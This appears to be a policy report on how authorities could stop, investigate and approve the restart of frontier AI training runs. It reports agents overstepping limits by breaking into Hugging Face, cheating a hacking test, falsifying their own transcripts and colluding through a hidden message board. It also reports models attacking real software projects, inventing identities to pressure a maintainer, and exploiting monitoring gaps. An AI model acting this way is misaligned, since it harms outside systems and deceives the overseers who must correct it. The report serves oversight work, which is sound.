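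Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this. An inspector would therefore have no text to check against. In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Neither government is known to have announced that the November round of the dialogue took place.

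The incident channel could still be a first step, though a government receiving a warning through it would have only the other government's word. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary, reports that leading companies in both countries don't give their governments the information the governments would need. It also says that many of the best technical experts in China work at institutes that can't demand access to companies' most advanced models.

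Mutual inspection would need far more law than this. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory during development. In the United States, Congress had to pass an act in 1998 before international chemical weapons inspectors could enter private plants against the owners' wishes. Without a similar act for AI, a president who had promised Beijing access to Larkfield would need Larkfield's permission.

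## Investigating what the project did

A project can still do harm after it has stopped. Its agents may have left stolen passwords on other machines, or the developer may be training another model by the same method. After confirming the stop, the overseer has to find out what the project did, whether the danger is contained and whether the flag was right. The overseer can also use these findings to judge whether the stop has the right scope. If only one model is at fault, officials can release the others, but if the fault comes from a training method the developer uses widely, the order may be too narrow.

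The best public example of such an investigation followed the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI investigated the breach with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research study how its agents had behaved. OpenAI and the researchers published separate reports on 26 August.

### Before and during the breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a short piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

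OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the start of the problem to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal system. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had taken over the shared system and overloaded it, OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

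Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the breach a day later. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The June alert therefore correctly flagged a problem, but staff misjudged it.

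### Three researchers, six days

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the outside investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood, was on contract to METR. They visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

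OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded four questions: how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its own security had been compromised and whether its planned repairs were adequate. A regulator deciding on a restart would need answers to all four.

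The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had to request data because they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant they couldn't test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances.

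OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 selected transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and at first the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

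OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. It had selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and attributed another six to agents in the set. They learned only at this stage that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this if the investigation had ended after two days, as planned.

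### What the agents were after

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

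The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, mainly by learning how the scoring worked and less by stealing answers. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and many of the agents had one of these impossible tasks. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents found a way within four hours to produce any flag without the break-in. But their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly, a check that OpenAI had never set up.

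At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, apparently aimed at the automated scorer and not at people, but the researchers could not rule out that they had missed some. More skilful falsification could also mislead investigators, who read the same transcripts.

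The investigators did much of their analysis with AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators couldn't be sure that it never misled them. With only six days, they had little choice but to use it. Another developer's model, running on an isolated machine, could have given a sample of the transcripts a second reading.

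### Comparing the two reports

| Question | OpenAI's account | Outside researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked? | Agents running two models, mainly the unreleased one | The same two models; about 700 agents |
| Why? | To solve the test; agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
| When did the behaviour begin? | In May, during training | Outside the agreed dates |
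| What did they reach at Hugging Face? | They ran code on 41 production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories | Traced the main steps but did not assess the full damage |
| Did training contribute? | Possibly | Outside the agreed questions |

The two reports agree on the models involved and the main events, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation, and the outside researchers relied on data from OpenAI. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

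Most of what the outsiders added was about how the agents were organised and how they reasoned. They described how a few agents assigned work to hundreds of others, and how some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also published excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI's report contains almost no such excerpts.

The public relies mostly on OpenAI and the advisers it hired to establish whether the danger was contained. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the end of the period the outside investigation covered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model, in a separate test, found security material left behind by earlier agents and used it to get administrator access. Shutting down the agents that caused a breach isn't enough to contain the danger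 if another model can use what they left.

### METR's procedure for incidents

In July, shortly before the investigation began, METR proposed a standard procedure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log cases where agents act against the intentions of their users or developers, and to investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

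Investigators would first establish what happened: which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular RL runs had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's remedy would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so investigators could do a narrower one first and publish the basic facts.

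| METR's request | Hugging Face investigation | METR's later agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not announced |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps | Wide access, including outside the incident dates |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
| Search the training data | No | Not announced |
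| Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with a possible extension |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. These tests can require retraining the model, so a stop order would need an exception for them.

### Anthropic's incidents

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

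Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. While assembling material for METR in August, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The prospect of outside scrutiny had improved the company's own investigation before METR reached any conclusions.

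Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' recorded reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Investigators therefore shouldn't assume that a model's stated reasons explain its behaviour. Anthropic looked for the source of the bias in the model's training but found no single root cause.

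METR agreed to investigate all four incidents but is not known to have published a result. METR's November report on AI-assisted development at Anthropic was a separate study, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* shows.

Two organisations have published findings on a different Mythos 5 incident. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs at the UK's AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed.

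AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Such comparisons can help officials decide which models a stop should cover. But neither investigator was neutral, because Anthropic had built the model and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access during the test.

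### Lessons from air crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can enter an accident site, inspect records and issue subpoenas, so it doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate. It can't ground aircraft or fine anyone. It recommends changes, and regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration decide whether to require them. No US agency is known to have comparable powers to investigate AI incidents.

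Engineers from the airline and manufacturer join the board's fact-finding teams, but the board keeps lawyers and insurers off them and decides the probable cause itself. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines jet, after Boeing shared details with the press. Investigators had no cockpit recording of the accident because the recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and nobody switched it off before that part was recorded over.

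Federal law bars anyone from using the board's final report as evidence in a claim for damages, although the underlying facts remain available. It also forbids the board to release cockpit voice recordings, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. AI investigators could treat a model's raw reasoning similarly. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI limited the researchers to 30 verbatim excerpts, and they had to paraphrase others.

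Investigators who have the model can replay an AI incident many times to see what would have prevented it, which the NTSB can't do with a plane crash. But an AI agent, unlike an aircraft, could falsify the record of what it did, so developers need to keep logs where agents can't reach them.

### Rules for investigating R7

The authority that stopped Larkfield's R7 run could set these rules.

1. **Preserve evidence before making repairs.** Larkfield copies the affected machines, logs and messages before it patches or deletes anything, unless the delay would let an attack continue. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access, so the outside researchers couldn't rule out that some entries had been altered.
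2. **Keep the model available for tests.** The order forbids R7 to use tools, so the authority has to approve any replay of its attacks. Investigators run it with simulated tools on machines that have no outside connection.
3. **Let investigators choose the samples.** Larkfield gives them a complete list of runs, and they select which to read, some at random. They also measure how much activity their records cover.
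4. **Let investigators set the dates.** They go back to the first sign of the behaviour and continue until they have accounted for anything the agents left behind.
5. **Test other models.** If they behave as R7 did, the authority should consider widening the stop. If even weaker models can do the same harm with tools that anyone can get, the flag may have exaggerated the danger.
6. **Separate fact-finding from blame.** The ban on punishing employees who talk to the overseer still applies, except to those who lie or destroy evidence. Courts may not use the investigators' conclusions to award damages. Prosecutors and plaintiffs, such as California in its suit against OpenAI, gather their own evidence.
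7. **Report in stages.** Investigators report a continuing danger immediately, publish the basic facts within 30 days and explain the causes when they can.
8. **Publish the limits.** The report states who set its scope, what Larkfield withheld and which questions remain open.

METR already follows much of the last rule. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed at the top that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but had redacted nothing. Anthropic did redact METR's November report, which limited the detail METR could give about its estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others speed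 up their own development.

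## Deciding whether work may restart

After investigators report on R7, someone has to decide whether Larkfield may train that kind of model again. If no one does, the outcome depends on the wording of the order. The Larkfield order lapses on 15 April unless the authority renews it, and a final order under the Frontier Act lapses after 90 days unless the commerce secretary again finds an imminent catastrophic risk. By contrast, a halted drug trial stays halted until regulators allow it to resume.

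An automatic lapse protects a developer from officials who lose interest or bear a grudge. But it puts the burden of proof on the secretary, who has less evidence than the developer, so a developer could answer few questions and wait for the order to expire. Missing evidence might not be enough for the secretary to renew an order. Congress could change that by making the lack of an adequate safety case a ground for renewal.

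### Who reports and who signs

The overseer should report the evidence, and the regulator or court that issued the order should decide whether work may restart. An overseer that approves a restart has a stake in the restart's success. If it later found the new run attacking other computers, reporting the attack would mean admitting its own mistake. An authority that collects all its own evidence may be tempted to look less hard for facts that count against the decision it prefers.

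Separating the roles achieves little if the authority has no engineers and signs whatever the overseer recommends. The overseer should therefore publish its findings before the authority decides, and the authority should respond in writing to each unresolved finding. A named official should sign the decision.

Developers also need to know the standard in advance. After the government forced Fable 5 offline in June, Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. He predicted that officials without a standard would refuse every request. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could draft tests for a restart, but companies with their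 own runs waiting shouldn't decide whether a particular run passes.

### A safety case for a training run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases come from safety-critical industries, where they usually concern whether a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training. A safety case breaks one main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest claim.

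On 28 September 2026, during its pause, OpenAI proposed its documentation rule for frontier RL runs. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover RL training but not a model's later use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

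Suppose Larkfield wants to start R8, a new RL run with a repaired scoring system. Its safety case could have three parts. The measures in the table are OpenAI's, and the last column gives a way an outsider might test each claim.

| Claim | Measures OpenAI proposed | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training: R8 isn't learning to cheat | Check training tasks with AI agents and by hand; penalise attempts to exploit the test; track whether the model recognises tests; hide its reasoning from automated graders | Re-grade a random sample of tasks and compare cheating rates across checkpoints |
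| Containment: an agent that tries to escape will fail | Use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes (isolated environments) and every service the model can reach | Repeat the attacks with a separate team |
| Monitoring: staff will notice an escape and stop it in time | Monitor actions live, missing few bad ones; page staff and pause the run automatically; keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit | Plant violations and time the shutdown |

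Graders shouldn't see the reasoning because a model that loses points for admitting a cheat may learn to cheat without admitting it.

None of the three claims is enough by itself. If a red team makes 3,000 escape attempts and all fail, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of such attempts would succeed. If R8's agents tried to escape a million times, that rate would still allow up to 1,000 escapes, and monitors that caught 99 per cent of those would miss ten.

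Even this assumes that an escaped agent is no more likely than any other to evade the monitors. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, in their pilot review of OpenAI, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The safety case therefore needs evidence about what happens when containment and monitoring fail together.

OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each case, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the case in their performance reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.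 Neither document is known to give anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation a veto.

### Can a developer judge itself?

One objection is that a developer writing its own case will argue for the answer it wants. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found the case full of errors and concluded that those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". He also criticised the independent adviser for not doing its job properly.

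Larkfield can write the case for restarting, provided that someone else can reject it. The developer knows its system better than anyone else, and an outsider writing the case would depend on the developer's information anyway. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators also prepare much of the safety evidence that regulators examine. The authority could also pay a second team to write the strongest case against R8, because a reviewer who reads only Larkfield's argument may miss whatever Larkfield missed.

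Another objection is that a model may pass its tests and still misbehave in real use. Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

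OpenAI took this as support for releasing models gradually and learning from each step. That is sensible if early failures are small, but less reassuring for a model like R7, whose first failure could be an attack on a hospital.

Developers can also replay old incidents to test new monitoring. OpenAI ran the records of the Hugging Face breach through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI built the system after studying that breach, so September's DNS escape was a fairer test because it was new. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the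 run.

### How the 2026 pauses ended

In all three cases the developer decided when to resume, and no outsider is known to have approved.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its paused research workloads one at a time. It did not publish the standard that the large RL run it was holding back had to meet before restarting. Its September post *Path to Astra* dates the restart of that run to 28 August, ten days after OpenAI announced the hold. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also from OpenAI, already required safeguards during development for models with the most dangerous capabilities, so the company was judging its own compliance with a rule it had written. Altman said the Trump administration formally reviewed Astra, according to Last Week in AI, but that review came before the model's release and is not known to have covered the restart.

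By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most of its RL while METR's outside review was still only a plan. The company kept some high-risk environments paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until it had an updated classifier. This was more careful than restarting everything at once, but hand review can miss problems. In the spring, Anthropic had frozen changes to its RL environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems and required each repaired one to be certified again. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

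In September, before restarting work on 1 October, OpenAI had AI agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults and, in a statement quoted by ANI, said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them. The statement doesn't rule out harder routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the fault in their source code in February but hadn't released a new version. A reviewer should therefore check whether the running software includes a fix, as well as whether the fix exists.

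OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can halt further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家. Staff would still have to find and end any programs the agents had already launched.

The next such decision is due in January 2027. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training for its next model from November, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will again make that judgment itself, but Amodei also wants a law that would let authorities block a model whose risks are unacceptable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control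 depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

A company may not stay willing to pause, because pausing costs money. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company in that position has a reason to be convinced by its own evidence that work can restart.

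### Nuclear plants, drug trials and aircraft

In other dangerous industries, a company often can't restart without a regulator's permission.

| Stopped activity | Duration | Who allowed the restart | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant, Ohio | February 2002 to March 2004 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A new reactor lid, repairs to emergency cooling, better management, and yearly outside assessments for five years |
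| Trial of JCAR015, a leukaemia treatment | About a week in July 2016 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Removal of one chemotherapy drug and revised trial documents |
| Boeing 737 MAX, in the United States | March 2019 to November 2020 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New flight-control software, rewiring, and simulator training for pilots |

At Davis-Besse, the commission's restart review covered more than the damaged lid. The long shutdown also exposed weaknesses in the emergency pumps and in the system that recirculates cooling water after a leak. Some of these might have gone unnoticed if the plant had restarted as soon as it had a new lid. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the commission had no specific guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down, and that its oversight hadn't produced accurate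 information about Davis-Besse's condition. Some of that information came from the owner, which in 2006 agreed to pay $28 million after prosecutors accused it of misleading the commission. The commission both inspected the plant and decided whether it could run, so it didn't have to respond to anyone else's findings.

The FDA stops a drug trial by imposing a clinical hold, sometimes by telephone. It can stop the whole trial or part of it, and must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has another 30 days to reply, but the hold remains until the agency lifts it. An AI authority could copy this arrangement, so that it has a deadline for answering the developer but the developer can't restart work just because the authority misses it.

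The JCAR015 trial shows how a quick restart can go wrong. Three patients had died after their brains swelled, and the developer, Juno Therapeutics, blamed a chemotherapy drug it had added to the treatment. The FDA let the trial resume without that drug. In November two more patients died of brain swelling, and Juno abandoned the treatment the following year. Juno's explanation had been plausible, but nobody had tested it. People investigating a stopped AI project may also be tempted to accept the first plausible cause.

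The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA had delegated much of the original certification work to Boeing employees, but when it lifted the grounding, it kept the final inspection of each new aircraft for its own staff. But Boeing could still influence the review. Senate investigators reported in December 2020 that Boeing staff had improperly coached test pilots during a simulator test for the aircraft's return. European regulators did their own review and waited until January 2021 to approve the aircraft.

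### A restart checklist for Larkfield

The authority could require the following before and after it lets R8 begin.

1. **Evidence about the stop.** The overseer certifies what it could confirm about R7 and lists what it couldn't. Investigators say which possible causes they have tested.
2. **A clean start.** R8 begins from a checkpoint saved before R7, with its hash on record. It uses no data that R7 wrote or graded. OpenAI's guidelines similarly ask developers to keep track of where a misaligned model's output has gone.
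3. **A safety case.** A senior Larkfield officer signs it. A team chosen by the authority tests it, without Larkfield's staff in the room.
4. **A written decision.** The overseer publishes its findings, and a named official answers the application within 30 days. The authority renews the stop order if it would otherwise lapse first.
5. **Staged limits.** R8 moves to the next stage only after a new report from the overseer and another signature from the authority.
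6. **Continued monitoring.** The overseer keeps its access to the job scheduler, network recorders and alerts. Larkfield may not reduce monitoring to save money, which could be tempting, since OpenAI puts the cost at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitors.
7. **Automatic stops.** R8 ends at once if an agent reaches an outside network, if staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, if monitoring fails, or if the overseer loses access or finds an undeclared R8 job. Only the authority can allow another restart.
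8. **An end date.** The conditions expire after a year without an automatic stop, unless the authority gives reasons for renewing them.

The stages could look like this, if each chip again does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Stage | Most chips | Shortest duration | Compute at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 days | About 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2 | 10,000 | 14 days | About 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
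| 3 | 100,000 | None | 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days |

An overseer can count chips, but chip limits don't measure danger, so the authority would also need test results from each stage. OpenAI has proposed limits based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published.

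### If the work never resumes

An order to stop a project permanently has to specify which parts of the project it ends. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised. But the Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that the company hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs. That may be safe, but a developer could revive a project the same way after officials thought they had ended it. The Larkfield order would need to specify whether R7's starting model, training tasks and scoring system may be used again.

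Larkfield shouldn't delete the R7 weights straight away, but it shouldn't keep them where its engineers could load them. The overseer could encrypt one copy, store it on a machine with no network connection, and supervise the deletion of every other copy it knows of.

The encryption key could then be split among five holders: Larkfield, the overseer, the authority, a court and a public institute. Under a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, any three of them could rebuild the key, while two would learn nothing about it. The key is the height at which a secret parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two points are consistent with any height. The weights could still be decrypted if one holder lost its share or refused to cooperate.

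Custody can easily become permanent. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus, and governments have repeatedly postponed its destruction because some scientists want it for research. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of it in a storage room near Washington. The authority should therefore set a review date for R7 and destroy the weights once the investigations and lawsuits are over, unless someone can show a specific need for them. If the holders destroy at least three of the five shares, nobody can read the encrypted copy. A copy that someone took before 1 March would still work, so Larkfield's duty to report any it finds should never expire.
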